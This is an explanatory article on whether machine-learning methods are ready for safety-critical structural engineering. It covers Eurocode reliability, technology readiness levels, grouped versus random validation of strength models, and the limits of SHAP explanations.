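# Artificial intelligence in structural engineering: which methods are ready for safety-critical use

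## How a structure is judged safe, and how readiness is measured

Structural engineering is the branch of civil engineering that deals with how buildings, bridges, towers and similar structures carry load. Structural engineers choose the shape, material and size of each part of a new structure, and they inspect and assess existing ones. Researchers have applied artificial intelligence (AI) to this work for decades, at first mostly to search for lighter designs. Since about 2015 they have increasingly used machine learning, in which a program adjusts its internal numbers until it reproduces a set of examples.

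Some of this is already used in practice. Dane and Naser (2025), in *Transforming Structural Engineering*, describe image-recognition programs that screen drone photographs for cracks and corrosion, and monitoring platforms that engineers in California and Japan have used to assess buildings immediately after earthquakes. A few firms use AI to generate and compare design options, but only early in a project.

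The research literature is large and leans heavily towards certain topics. *Systematic Mapping of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Finite-Element-Based Structural Engineering* (2026), from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, surveys papers that combine AI with finite element analysis, the standard computer method that divides a structure into small elements and solves the equations of mechanics for them. The researchers searched three databases in October 2025 and found 5,995 unique records. They kept 3,345 as relevant and had a language model classify 372 of those from the full text, with people checking a selection of the labels. Yearly output rose from about 36 papers before 2010 to more than 480 after 2020. Design optimisation fell from 43% of the relevant papers before 2015 to 26% after 2020, while prediction of structural performance, such as strength or service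 life, rose from 20% to 39%.

The search behind this count required the words "finite element" or their abbreviation, so it will have missed much of the work on crack photographs and bridge sensors. About 38% of the recent records came from mechanical engineering and 33% from structural engineering. Of the 372 papers, 230 deal with optimisation and 142 with surrogate models, which are fast models trained to imitate the results of a slower calculation such as finite element analysis. The group did not grade the quality of the papers. It did note that papers seldom report standard benchmarks for accuracy and that links to commercial software and design standards are still partial, so a heavily researched topic can still be far from producing a usable tool.

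The hard cases are safety-critical uses, where an undetected wrong result could cause a structural failure that injures or kills people. Deciding whether a method is ready for such a use requires some understanding of what engineers mean by "safe" and what technology managers mean by "ready".

### Load effect against resistance

Engineers check a structure one part, or member, at a time. For each member, they calculate the load effect, such as the pull in a rod or the bending in a beam, and compare it with the resistance, which is the load or force the member can carry before it fails. The member passes if its resistance is at least as large as the load effect.

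A limit state is the point at which a structure stops doing its job. BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural design* (2002), the British edition of the European standard EN 1990, distinguishes ultimate limit states, which involve collapse, rupture or overturning, from serviceability limit states, which involve floors that sag or vibrate too much and other problems that make a building unpleasant to use but not dangerous.

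Engineers can't know a structure's strength or its future loads exactly, because concrete varies from batch to batch and nobody can predict how much snow will fall over the next fifty years. They therefore start from cautious "characteristic" values. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) lists the usual ones. For most materials, the value is a strength that only 5% of the material falls below. For wind and snow, it is a load with a 2% chance of being exceeded in any one year. Engineers then apply partial factors, multiplying each load by one factor and dividing the strength by another. *EN 1990 'Eurocode'* (2025), by Formichi, who chairs the committee behind the standard, gives load factors of 1.35 for permanent loads, such as the structure's own weight, and 1.50 for variable loads, such as snow, wind and people. For strength,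 Köhler and colleagues use 1.0 for steel, 1.3 for timber and 1.5 for concrete in compression.

For example, a steel rod might hold up a permanent load of 100 kilonewtons (about ten tonnes) and a variable load of 50 kilonewtons. The design load is 1.35 × 100 + 1.50 × 50 = 210 kilonewtons. If the steel yields at 355 newtons per square millimetre, the rod needs a cross-section of about 592 square millimetres, compared with 423 without the factors. The factors therefore add 40% more steel, and the cautious characteristic values provide some further margin.

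### The reliability index

The factors stand in for a probability. Write R for resistance, E for load effect and g = R − E for the margin between them. Since R and E are uncertain, so is g, and the member fails if g drops to zero or below. Engineers usually express the probability of that, P_f, as a reliability index β, which measures the safety margin in standard deviations. The conversion, in JCSS's *Reliability* (JCSS is the Joint Committee on Structural Safety), is

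β = −Φ⁻¹(P_f)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If g follows a normal distribution, β is just the average margin divided by its standard deviation. A higher β means a lower probability of failure. Formichi gives β = 3.8 over 50 years as the central value in the Eurocodes, the European family of design standards. That is a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000.

A few factors can't achieve this target for every material and load. Köhler and colleagues sized members by the rules in 810 design cases, covering nine combinations of material and failure mode, and computed β for each. Under the first of three permitted ways of combining loads, the average β was 3.74, with common cases weighted more heavily. Individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, or from roughly 8 failures in 1,000 to 3 in a million. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required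 by the Eurocodes* reports averages generally above the target, but with wide scatter and an appreciable share of cases below it. Different assumptions about loads and materials can change β by this much, and Köhler and colleagues warn against relying on their absolute figures. They add that nobody has reported higher failure rates in about twenty years of Eurocode use.

The committee's confidence in the factors of 1.35 and 1.50 rests partly on the many buildings that have stayed up, and a new AI method has no such record. Köhler and colleagues showed that using a separate factor for each kind of variable load would cut the scatter in β by about half, but would raise the factor for snow from 1.50 to 2.35. Formichi quotes Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues, who argue for caution in *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* because the theory is open to question, the change could be expensive,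 and the existing record gives no urgent reason to make it.

The reliability a structure needs depends on the consequences of its failure. The Eurocodes sort structures into consequence classes, and in *Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes NDPs*, Markova, Sousa and colleagues describe recommended values of the reliability index β for three reliability classes tied to those consequences. A barn that people seldom enter would be in a low class, a block of flats in a middle one and a packed grandstand in a high one. The second generation of EN 1990 has five consequence classes, CC0 to CC4, and designers may use rules other than the Eurocodes for structures in CC0. National authorities make the final decision on the target reliability.

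EN 1990, in the text Formichi presents, "does not make allowance for gross human errors". A forgotten load or a misplaced decimal point can use up the whole safety margin, and β accounts for neither. The standard leaves such mistakes to quality management, which covers who may design, how closely someone else checks the design, and how inspectors supervise the building work. An undetected blunder by an AI tool seems to belong in the same category, and if so, the partial factors do not dependably protect against it. Köhler and colleagues do include the ordinary scatter of a prediction formula, as "model uncertainty" (7% for concrete beams in bending, 20% for pile foundations), and calibration can in principle do the same for a learned formula.

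EN 1990 also requires robustness, meaning that an unforeseen event should not cause damage out of proportion to its cause. Formichi's example is Ronan Point, a London tower block where a gas explosion in one flat brought down an entire corner of the building in 1968. A robust structure may survive one badly sized member, but it is less likely to survive if every member has the same mistake.

### Training data, test data and distribution shift

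A machine-learning model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. Developers give it training data, which are examples with known answers, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers until the model's outputs come close to those answers. The developers then try the model on test data, which they held back from training. The accuracy in a paper's abstract is usually measured on test data.

Testing a model on held-back data shows whether it has merely memorised its training examples. It shows less about generalisation, which is how well the model performs on cases that differ from those examples. If developers shuffle one laboratory's beam tests and hold back every fifth beam, the held-back beams will resemble the training beams in size, concrete and test rig. The usual threat to generalisation is distribution shift, a difference between the model's training data and the data it receives in use,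 such as deeper beams, older concrete, another camera or a colder climate. A model given a beam three times deeper than any in its training data still returns a strength, with the same number of decimal places as for a familiar beam.

The surrogate studies in the Norwegian mapping usually rely on cross-validation, in which developers hold back each portion of the data in turn, and on comparison with extra finite element runs. Some also test on earthquake records not used in training. But the reference answer in these checks is nearly always another calculation, so a surrogate can match finite element analysis closely and still reproduce every mistake in the finite element model.

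Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, complain that developers generally train and test on a handful of curated datasets, with no safeguards for what comes later. In one of their examples, a model for images of brain tissue is valid only for images from exactly the same sensor as the training images, and must be fully retrained if the source changes. Crack detectors also work from images, so their results are also suspect after a change of drone or camera.

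### How much testing a low error rate takes

Suppose a tool makes a serious error with unknown probability p, and testers run n independent trials without seeing one. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

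A hundred trials without an error show only that the error rate is probably below 3%. A thousand show that it is probably below 0.3%. Showing that it is probably below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an error, or about 47,000 if one error occurs.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same conditions as the later use. Thirty thousand image patches cut from photographs of fifty bridges amount to far fewer than thirty thousand independent trials, because patches from one bridge share the same concrete, lighting and camera. If the conditions of use differ from those of the trials, which is called distribution shift, an engineer can learn nothing from the bound. Someone must also decide beforehand what counts as an error, which for a strength prediction might be any value more than 20% too high.

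A model's error rate and a structure's failure probability measure different things. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 is per answer, while the Eurocode's 7 in 100,000, which corresponds to β = 3.8, is per member over fifty years. Several things also have to go wrong between a bad answer and a collapse. In an invented example, a tool gives the wrong size for 1 member in 100. Half of these errors make the member too strong, and the safety margin absorbs 9 in 10 of the others. The remaining errors are big enough to make the member fail during its life, but a checker catches 9 in 10 of them. The result is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00005, or 5 failures in 100,000 members. Without the checker, the figure would be 5 in 10,000, about seven times the Eurocode value. In real projects, most of these numbers are unknown.

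The comparison can also mislead in the other direction. A building with 1,000 members, each sized by a tool with an error rate of 1 in 10,000, has almost a 10% chance of containing at least one wrong member if the errors are independent. They may not be, because a fault in a widely used model can recur wherever similar inputs occur, whereas an engineer's slip usually stays in one project.

### Technology readiness levels

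Readiness is measured on its own scale, the technology readiness levels (TRLs), which the US space agency NASA introduced in the 1980s with seven levels. According to the National Academies, a 1995 white paper extended the scale to nine. Level 1 means that someone has observed a basic principle, and level 9 means that the technology has been proven in operation. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* lists the evidence needed to complete each level, from a peer-reviewed publication for level 1 to documented results from an actual mission for level 9.

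Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, a European Commission report, apply the nine levels to AI and group them by where testing happens. Levels 1 to 4 are tested in the laboratory, 5 and 6 in an environment that resembles the real one, and 7 to 9 in real operation. Lavin and colleagues wrote a version for machine learning that runs from 0 to 9. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, merge these two schemes with a third and match the levels as shown in the table below. The last column illustrates what evidence might support a crack detector at each level.

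| TRL | Meaning | Machine-learning level | A crack detector at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | 0 | A study of how cracks differ from shadows in an image |
| 2 | Concept formulated | 1 | First trials on a few sample photographs |
| 3 | Experimental proof of concept | 2 | Measured accuracy on a public set of crack photographs |
| 4 | Validated in the laboratory | 3 | Camera, model and reporting software working together indoors |
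| 5 | Validated in a relevant environment | 4 | Tests on real photographs of the intended kind of bridge |
| 6 | Demonstrated in a relevant environment | 5 | A trial as one step in a full mock inspection |
| 7 | Prototype demonstrated in operation | 6–7 | A pilot on working bridges, alongside normal inspection |
| 8 | Complete and qualified | 8 | A final version that meets every requirement, with certification where the field demands it |
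| 9 | Proven in operation | 9 | Routine service, with monitoring for changes in the images |

Under this matching, a paper that reports only its accuracy on a benchmark dataset is evidence for level 3, however high that accuracy is.

The machine-learning version adds requirements about data that the original scale lacks. Synthetic or sample data are enough at its lower levels, but from level 4 Lavin and colleagues require real data from the intended use, and at level 6 they want developers to test the model on data collected from other sources. Level 7 adds tests of how outputs should relate to each other. In a linear structural analysis, for instance, doubling every load should double every deflection, so testers can tell that a surrogate is faulty if it breaks this rule, even without knowing the correct deflections. At level 8 the model may run in "shadow mode", processing live data without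 anyone acting on its results. Level 9 requires continuous monitoring for drift in the data, and any change to a deployed model sends it back to level 7 or lower. A whole system is rated at the level of its least ready part.

Vasquez and colleagues are stricter on some points. They cap a project's level if its description mentions a gap, such as poor data quality or unclear legal rights to the data. They allow no level above 7 in a regulated field without certification. If structural design counts as such a field, an uncertified AI design tool cannot rise above 7, no matter how many firms use it.

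Assigning a readiness level remains a matter of judgement. Vasquez and colleagues had a language model grade ten graduate theses under different rules. The average level was 6.2 when the model was given the Commission's scale as a single prompt, and 4.5 under their own scheme, which enforced its caps separately. A thesis on detecting tomatoes scored 7 on the Commission's scale and 4 under their scheme. Only the last step down, from 5 to 4, came from a cap, which applied because the real test images were unbalanced between classes. The study covered only ten theses and had no expert grades to show which levels were right, but a gap of three levels is a good reason to ask what evidence supports any single level.

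Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found that AI reaches high readiness levels for narrow tasks and much lower ones for general tasks. Robot vacuum cleaners are at level 9 because they only vacuum floors. A robot that also picks up objects and works around people and pets would rank lower. A driverless train may be ready for a subway but not for the general railway. Similarly, a level reached for simply supported concrete beams doesn't apply to every beam in a building.

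### Three kinds of use

Even a well-founded readiness level does not account for what depends on the method's answer. Vasquez and colleagues cite case studies by Browne and colleagues, who work on defence, in which commercially mature systems rated at level 9 scored as low as level 1 on a scale that counted AI-specific risks. For structures, much of the risk depends on what people do with the output, and these uses fall into three kinds.

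In *advisory use*, the AI output only directs an engineer's attention, and no design or safety decision is based on it. In *checked use*, engineers use the output only after a check that does not rely on the AI. In *unchecked use*, a design or safety decision is based on the AI output alone.

A crack detector that misses 5% of serious cracks is fit for advisory use, where an inspector looks at every photograph anyway and uses the detector to decide which ones to open first. A miss then loses the inspector a little time. The same detector, with the same accuracy and readiness level, is unacceptable if the bridge's owner cancels site visits wherever it finds nothing, because one serious crack in twenty would go unseen.

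Checked use is hard to get right because the check has to cover the error that matters. If an inspector measures by hand every crack that the detector reports, this removes false alarms but does not find the cracks the detector missed. A surrogate model in design is easier to check. An engineer can use it to search thousands of layouts and then run a full finite element analysis on the best one. If the surrogate was wrong about that layout, the analysis can reveal the error. If it wrongly rejected a better layout, the client may pay for some extra steel. The check must also be independent. A second network trained on the same data is likely to make the same errors as the first, whereas a hand calculation from a design standard does not depend on those data. The degree of independence needed depends on the consequences of a mistake.

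An AI tool can also go from advisory to unchecked use without any change to its software. Dane and Naser describe engineers who upload a reinforcement schedule and a set of shop drawings and ask an AI tool for a first cross-check, which takes seconds and points to areas of concern. They call this nowhere near a complete review. The use is advisory as long as a complete review follows, but it becomes unchecked if a hurried engineer skips that review because the tool found nothing. Dane and Naser see a similar possibility in bridge monitoring, where an engineer is now the intermediary between the AI system and the owner, but the system could one day notify the owner directly.

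## Predicting the strength of members from test data

The pull a steel rod can resist follows directly from its cross-sectional area and the strength of the steel. Other kinds of resistance are harder to derive. For example, when a concrete floor slab sits directly on a column, the column can punch through the slab at a load that depends on how cracks form, how rough their faces are and how much steel crosses them. For failures like this, the equations in design standards rely heavily on laboratory tests. Machine learning uses the same tests, but an algorithm finds the relationship between a member's properties and its strength.

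### From a table of tests to a strength

The data come as a table in which each row is one laboratory test or finite element simulation. Each column holds one input, such as the depth of the slab or the strength of its concrete, except the last, which holds the load at which the specimen failed.

Many of the most accurate models are collections of decision trees. To build a tree, an algorithm tries every possible cut-off for every input, such as "depth below 180 mm", and keeps the one that splits the specimens into two groups with strengths closest to their own group's average. It then splits each group again in the same way until the groups are small. For a new slab, the program follows the cut-offs to one final group, called a leaf, and returns the average strength of the training specimens in it.

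A single tree is erratic, because a few different tests can change all of its cuts. A random forest averages hundreds of trees. The algorithm builds each one from a random redraw of the rows and lets it choose from only a few randomly picked inputs at each cut. Boosted trees work in sequence instead, with each new tree fitted to the errors that remain:

F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + η × h_m(x)

Here F_m is the model after m trees, h_m is the newest tree and η is a small number that limits how much each tree can change the result. XGBoost and CatBoost are two popular programs of this kind. An XGBoost model for punching strength, discussed below, adds up 800 trees with at most three levels of cuts each and η = 0.03.

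Neither method represents mechanics. A random forest can't predict a strength above the highest in its training data, because it only averages strengths from that data. Once a slab is deeper than the deepest one in the training data, further depth doesn't change either method's prediction, because the slab is already past the last cut-off for depth.

### What an R² of 0.90 measures

Aziz, Osabel and colleagues (2025), in *State-of-the-Art Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Structural Engineering*, reviewed 100 studies from 2020 to 2024 on concrete, steel and composite structures. They report accuracies above 0.80 for the common algorithms and an average of 0.90 for optimised and hybrid ones. These figures are values of R², the coefficient of determination:

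R² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² / Σ(measured − average)²

R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for a model that predicts the average strength for every specimen, and negative for a worse one. An R² of 0.90 means that the model's squared errors add up to a tenth of those from always predicting the average. It doesn't mean that 90% of the predictions are right, or that they are within 10% of the measured strength.

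R² also depends on how varied the specimens are. If a database mixes slabs that fail at 50 kilonewtons (kN) with slabs that fail at 3,000 kN, a model can score well just by distinguishing small slabs from large ones. Aziz and colleagues add that a model with a high R² can still have a consistent bias and a few very large errors. R² also counts overestimates and underestimates of strength equally, although overestimates are the dangerous errors for a designer.

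Some of the reviewed scores are very high, such as 0.999 for a model of concrete wear based on 216 data points. But Aziz and colleagues note that developers test only a small proportion of published machine-learning models on wholly independent data. More often they split one database at random. *An Interpretable Ensemble Machine Learning Framework for Predicting the Ultimate Flexural Capacity*, for instance, reports a test R² of 0.988 for concrete beams with basalt-fibre bars, using 220 samples split into 80% for training and 20% for testing.

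### Nine combinations of thickness and slot length

*Beyond development* (Esteghamati, Bean and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest demonstration of what a random split can hide. It uses a published database of 3,512 finite element simulations of cold-formed steel channels (thin folded sections) with slots cut into them to predict the shear force at which each channel fails.

The team first tested 18 kinds of model with ordinary cross-validation, splitting the rows into ten random groups and testing on each group after training on the other nine. Tree-based models had a root mean square error (RMSE) of around 5,000, compared with about 21,000 for linear models. RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives extra weight to large errors. The paper doesn't state the unit, but newtons would be plausible.

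The thickness of the steel and the length of the slots mattered far more than the other inputs. The simulations used only a few values of each, so the 3,512 channels contain just nine combinations. The team therefore repeated the cross-validation, keeping all channels with the same combination together in either the training set or the test set.

| Model | RMSE, random groups | RMSE, whole combinations held out | Median error, random groups | Median error, whole combinations held out |
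|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 11,927 | 27,240 | 3,763 | 10,055 |
| Tuned random forest | 5,591 | 37,320 | 684 | 14,241 |
| Linear model, all inputs | 20,830 | 26,674 | 11,180 | 15,231 |
| Linear model, thickness and slot length only | 20,356 | 24,106 | 3,833 | 4,713 |

The tuned forest went from best of the four to worst. Its typical (median) error grew about twentyfold.

On average, about 390 channels share each combination of thickness and slot length. When a random tenth of the data is held out for testing, about 350 of those 390 remain in the training data. The forest therefore predicts the strength of a "new" channel after training on about 350 others with the same thickness and slot length, which differ only in lesser inputs such as flange width or bend radius. Its trees split the data by thickness and slot length, arrive at a leaf full of these similar channels and return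 their average, which is close to looking the answer up.

When a whole combination is held out, the training data no longer include closely related channels. In an invented example with one input, suppose that channels 1, 2 and 3 mm thick fail at 20, 50 and 90 kN. A tree trained only on the 1 mm and 3 mm channels has two leaves, so it predicts either 20 or 90 kN for a 2 mm channel. A straight line through the same two points gives 55 kN. The tree is off by at least 30 kN, even though 2 mm is well inside the range of its data. With the real channels, Esteghamati and colleagues found that the forests also did badly on some combinations in the middle of the range.

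The tuning probably made this worse. Each cut in the ordinary forest was limited to three randomly picked inputs, while each cut in the tuned forest could use any of the 14. The tuned trees could therefore cut by thickness and slot length almost every time, which is ideal if the training data includes the right combination but harmful otherwise.

The better linear model has only four coefficients and predicts the logarithm of strength from thickness, slot length and their product. Its RMSE of 24,106 is still poor, and the team doesn't offer the model as a design formula. But its error was about as large on familiar combinations as on new ones, so its random-split score was a fair indication of how poorly it would predict new combinations. A developer who looked only at random cross-validation would have chosen the tuned forest.

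Holding out one of only nine combinations may be a harsh test, since a combination at the edge of the range forces the model to extrapolate. For a manufacturer who makes channels only in those nine combinations, the random split is the right test, and 5,591 is the relevant figure. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for medical and applied research, makes the equivalent point about hospitals: a split that mixes sites can be appropriate if the model will serve the same mixture of established sites. The random split does not suit a general design tool, because its users will need predictions for channels of any thickness.

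### Holding out laboratories and test series

Specimens from the same laboratory test programme tend to be alike. After a random split, nearly every specimen in the test set has others from its own programme in the training data.

In *Explainable Machine Learning for Punching Shear and Post-Failure Integrity*, Elbelacy, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that their model predicted punching strength less accurately when tested on sources left out of its training. They trained XGBoost on 1,068 tests of slab–column connections from 111 published sources. With a random split, R² was 0.932 and the average error was 43 kN. When they kept all tests from a source on the same side of the split, and chose the model's settings without using the held-out sources, R² fell to 0.858 and the average error rose to 66 kN. They also set aside 23 complete sources from the start, and on these R² was 0.793. The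 average error was 55 kN, lower than in the grouped test despite the worse R², because the two sets of slabs differ in how widely their strengths vary.

These losses are moderate, but two problems don't show in the average. One is that 92% of the tests are of interior columns, with slab on all sides. In a grouped test, R² was 0.886 for interior columns, 0.309 for columns at the edge of a slab and −0.851 for columns at a corner, which nearly every building with a flat slab has. The corner figure is based on only 34 tests and is very uncertain (95% interval −3.1 to 0.1), but the predictions for corner columns were off by 85% on average.

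The other problem is that the model's overestimates fall mostly on the weaker slabs. This follows from the stricter grouped test, where the overestimates and underestimates cancelled almost exactly in kilonewtons, but the model overestimated by 14% on average as a percentage of each slab's measured strength. With the ordinary random split into training and test specimens, the average overestimate was about 4%.

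The loss of accuracy can be much larger. *Material-Efficient Selection of Externally Bonded Fiber-Reinforced Polymer Composites for RC Shear Strengthening* (Ali and Farghaly, 2026) uses 359 tests from 43 programmes to predict how much shear resistance glued-on sheets of carbon, glass and other fibres add to concrete beams. R² fell from 0.802 with tests grouped at random to 0.526 with each programme's tests kept in the same group, and to 0.394 with one programme held out at a time.

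Ali and Farghaly found that when a programme was new to the model, 64% of the mean squared error came from an offset common to the whole programme, compared with 12% under random splitting. The model overestimated the strength of all of a laboratory's beams or underestimated all of them. Ali and Farghaly attribute this to conditions missing from the 16 inputs, such as fabrication quality and the loading arrangement. The model was only slightly better at ranking beams within a programme, with a median rank correlation of 0.45. They conclude that it is better suited to comparing alternatives for one member than to predicting absolute strength.

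If most of the error is a common offset, a few tests from the new setting might remove much of it. Results for concrete mixes give this some support. *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (2026) reports a marked improvement on unfamiliar kinds of concrete after the researchers added even a few samples of the new kind. A precast factory may be able to break a few beams to get such data, but someone assessing a single old bridge can't.

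Studies of materials show how widely the size of the effect varies:

- For the tensile strength of steel, *SteelAgent* (2026) reports an R² above 0.85 on random splits for two kinds of boosted trees. When the researchers held out whole families of steel, the figures were 0.11 and 0.35.
- *Data-Efficient Indentation Size Effect Mitigation in Steels Using Machine Learning* (2026) comes close to repeating the slotted-channel result with measured data. The researchers trained models on two steels and predicted the hardness of a third that lay between them. Tree-based models missed by 24%, and ridge regression, a form of linear model, by 6 to 7%.
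- Transfer between laboratories went fairly well for geopolymers, a cement-free relative of concrete. *A Stacking Ensemble-Based Framework for Predicting the Compressive Strength of Microwave-Cured Geopolymers* held out 20 laboratory studies one at a time and found a median RMSE of 3.88 megapascals.

A random-split score therefore can't be reduced by a standard amount, so someone has to run the grouped test on the same data.

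Holding out whole groups of related tests is still necessary after duplicate rows are removed. In *A Large Open Multi-Energy Corpus of Soil Compaction Tests, with Machine-Learning Baselines* (2026), repeated rows had only a small effect on the score, while holding out whole groups had an effect about ten times as large. Splitting related rows between the training and test sets is enough to inflate a model's score, even if no two rows are identical. The same problem occurs within a single experiment, because a load–deflection curve supplies hundreds of nearly identical points. *Influence of Training–Testing Data Variation on ML-Based Deflection Prediction* therefore keeps all the points from one beam in the same set.

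More data helps if it comes from more sources. Elbelacy and colleagues cut their grouped error from 141 to 95 kN by using all of the training sources instead of a fifth of them. Increasing the number of trees from 800 to 1,500 did not reduce it. However, a new test programme costs far more than a bigger model.

### Similar accuracy, different explanations

A structural engineer might reasonably accept a less than perfect model if it gave sound reasons for its answers. This is the appeal of explainable AI, and of one technique in particular. SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, divides each prediction among the inputs:

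prediction = baseline + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

The baseline is the model's average output, M is the number of inputs, and each φ is one input's contribution. The method comes from Lloyd Shapley's work in game theory on how to share a payoff among players. To find φ for the depth of a slab, the program calculates how much the prediction changes when depth is added to the inputs already known, then averages this change over every order in which the inputs could be added. In an invented example, a slab's predicted strength of 420 kN is the baseline of 300 kN, plus 90 kN for its depth and 40 kN for its concrete, minus 10 kN for its light reinforcement.

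The arithmetic describes the model exactly, but it may not describe the slab, and the second example from Esteghamati and colleagues gives reason to doubt that it does. They used 164 laboratory tests of earthquake-resisting reinforced concrete walls to predict drift capacity, which is how far the top of a wall can move sideways, relative to its height, before the wall loses its strength. Drift capacity measures deformation rather than resistance, but the statistical problem is the same.

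An earlier formula by Abdullah and Wallace ties drift capacity mainly to two inputs, the slenderness of the wall and the shear stress in it. A random forest given just these two reached an R² of 0.68 on the test walls. When the team replaced shear stress with all the other inputs in the database, R² fell to about 0.52. They then kept only the inputs that looked most important in this second model, as a developer might do to reduce overfitting, and R² recovered only to about 0.56. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Importance scores cannot be used to detect it because they cover only the inputs that the model has.

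In the other half of the experiment, the team trained two forests on four inputs each, with only slenderness in common. The first forest's other inputs described the spacing and extent of the reinforcement at the ends of the wall. The second's were the vertical load, the quality of the steel and the amount of reinforcement tying the wall's ends together. On the test walls, R² was 0.51 for one and 0.52 for the other.

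Shapley values ranked slenderness first in both forests. Spacing and extent came next in the first forest, while steel quality and the amount of tying reinforcement came next in the second. An engineer's idea of how to build a better wall would therefore depend on which ranking they saw. In a support vector machine, another type of model, more tying reinforcement raised the predicted drift capacity, whereas in the second forest it lowered the prediction once the amount was already large.

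A problem is underspecified when, as here, the data can't distinguish between several models. Esteghamati and colleagues think it most likely that none of the extra inputs explains drift. The forest with only the two physical inputs did score higher than either four-input forest. But all of these scores come from roughly 50 test walls, so the exact gaps are weak evidence, and the disagreement between the explanations is the more reliable finding.

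Statisticians have long known about this. *VAR* (2025) traces it to Leo Breiman, who noted that many distinct models can perform about equally well on one task. Researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set, and it undermines the usual practice of judging an input's importance from a single model. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cites work by Watson and colleagues in which explanations changed even within one type of model, depending on a neural network's random starting weights and the order of its training samples. But in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), 27 models of wine quality all had the same top input for practically every wine. That dataset is simple. Structural databases are small and have overlapping inputs, so models trained on them probably disagree more about which inputs matter.

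Two recent structural studies show how measures of an input's importance can mislead. Elbelacy and colleagues found that the type of connection (interior, edge or corner) had a small SHAP contribution. This may be because 92% of the tests were of one type, so it doesn't show that the type hardly matters. Ali and Farghaly compared several measures of importance. One, which looks at each input separately, ranked the tensile strength of the fibre sheet first, while SHAP ranked the beam's depth, width and internal steel links highest. When they removed all five sheet properties and retrained the model, R² dropped by only 0.002. The sheet strengthens the beam, so its properties can hardly be irrelevant, even if extra layers bring less and less benefit. Yet an engineer using their model to assess a stiffer sheet would see almost no effect, because going from a flexible to a stiff sheet changed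 the prediction by 0.3 kN, compared with 51 kN for going from a shallow to a deep beam.

SHAP is still useful for rejecting models. If it shows that a model's predicted strength falls as the concrete gets stronger, something is probably wrong. Plausible SHAP results are only weak evidence that a model is reliable, yet papers often rely on them for this. The study of basalt-fibre beams mentioned above treats SHAP and similar plots as confirmation that its model is reliable. Aziz and colleagues make a similar claim for a model of concrete-filled steel columns because SHAP ranked the expected forces highest, although they also warn that correlated inputs can mislead. Both forest models for walls would have passed this test, since both ranked slenderness first. Elbelacy and colleagues are more careful and count agreement with mechanics only as a check on plausibility, because they had built some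 of their inputs from the known mechanics of punching.

### Comparison with code equations

Learned models usually predict strength more accurately than the equations in design standards on the same tests. *Data-Driven Approach to Derive Equation for Predicting Ultimate Shear Strength* surveys models for concrete beams without stirrups, the steel links that resist shear, and finds them consistently more accurate than code provisions and mechanics-based formulas. *Machine Learning Prediction of the Compressive Bearing Capacity of Concrete-Filled Steel Tubes* compares a random forest with six design codes. The scatter in the ratio of predicted to measured strength was 9% for the forest and 18 to 22% for the codes. However, four of the measured strengths in the paper's list of 31 columns occur twice, so some of the specimens may be nominally identical. If a random split put one specimen of such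 a pair in the training data and the other in the test data, it would improve the forest's results but not the codes'.

Elbelacy and colleagues compared XGBoost with design codes for punching on 214 randomly chosen tests, with all safety factors removed. The average error was 44 kN for XGBoost, 106 kN for the American code (ACI 318-19) and 173 kN for Eurocode 2. The model had trained on slabs from the same sources as these, so its 66 kN error in the strict grouped test is fairer to compare with the codes' errors. That figure covers the whole database, so the comparison is rough, but the model seems to keep much of its advantage. Its scatter on unfamiliar sources is also the scatter that matters for design, because a larger scatter means a lower design value.

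Engineers fitted the code equations to tests too, which is a good reply to much of the above criticism of machine learning. Those equations can also fail outside their data. *Shear behaviour of thick slabs* (Collins, Quach and Bentz, 2020) reports tests to failure on a strip of slab 4 metres thick and a companion 300 mm thick. It found that the 2014 American code can give dangerously high estimates of shear strength for very thick slabs without shear reinforcement. The code's equation was in force, and anyone who designed a thick foundation slab with it was extrapolating, perhaps without knowing.

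Engineers had reason to distrust the code equation for thick slabs long before anyone tested one 4 metres thick. According to the University of Toronto's *Shear brilliance*, a theory that Frank Vecchio and Michael Collins developed in 1986 already implied a substantial size effect in such members. Because the theory describes how cracked concrete carries shear, it can be applied to a 4-metre slab as well as a 300 mm one, though its prediction may be wrong. A random forest trained on thin slabs can't predict how strength changes in thicker ones, because its prediction stops changing with depth beyond the range of its training data.

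The form of the equation also matters. A code equation has a handful of coefficients, and an engineer can read it, put in a depth of 4 metres and judge whether the result makes sense. The committee behind the American code was able to correct the fault by adding a size factor in the 2019 edition. In the slotted-channel example, researchers fitted all four models to data, and the one with four coefficients lost the least accuracy on new combinations. Forests and code equations are both fitted to tests, but they differ in how much freedom the fit had and whether there is any mechanics behind it.

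Some researchers now try to derive explicit formulas using machine learning. *Machine-Learning-Based Probabilistic Model and Design-Oriented Formula of Shear Strength Capacity* does this for beams of ultra-high-performance concrete. It uses grouped cross-validation and produces an equation that fits in a spreadsheet and is meant to complement mechanics-based checks. It leaves blind tests across several laboratories and the calibration of resistance factors to future work.

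## Turning a learned strength prediction into a design value

A strength prediction is a best estimate. If it is unbiased, roughly half of real members are weaker than predicted, whether the prediction comes from a random forest or an equation. Engineers need a much lower figure, the design value, which very few members fall short of. The Eurocodes have a procedure for deriving the design value from the prediction, and its arithmetic works for any model that predicts strength from a member's properties.

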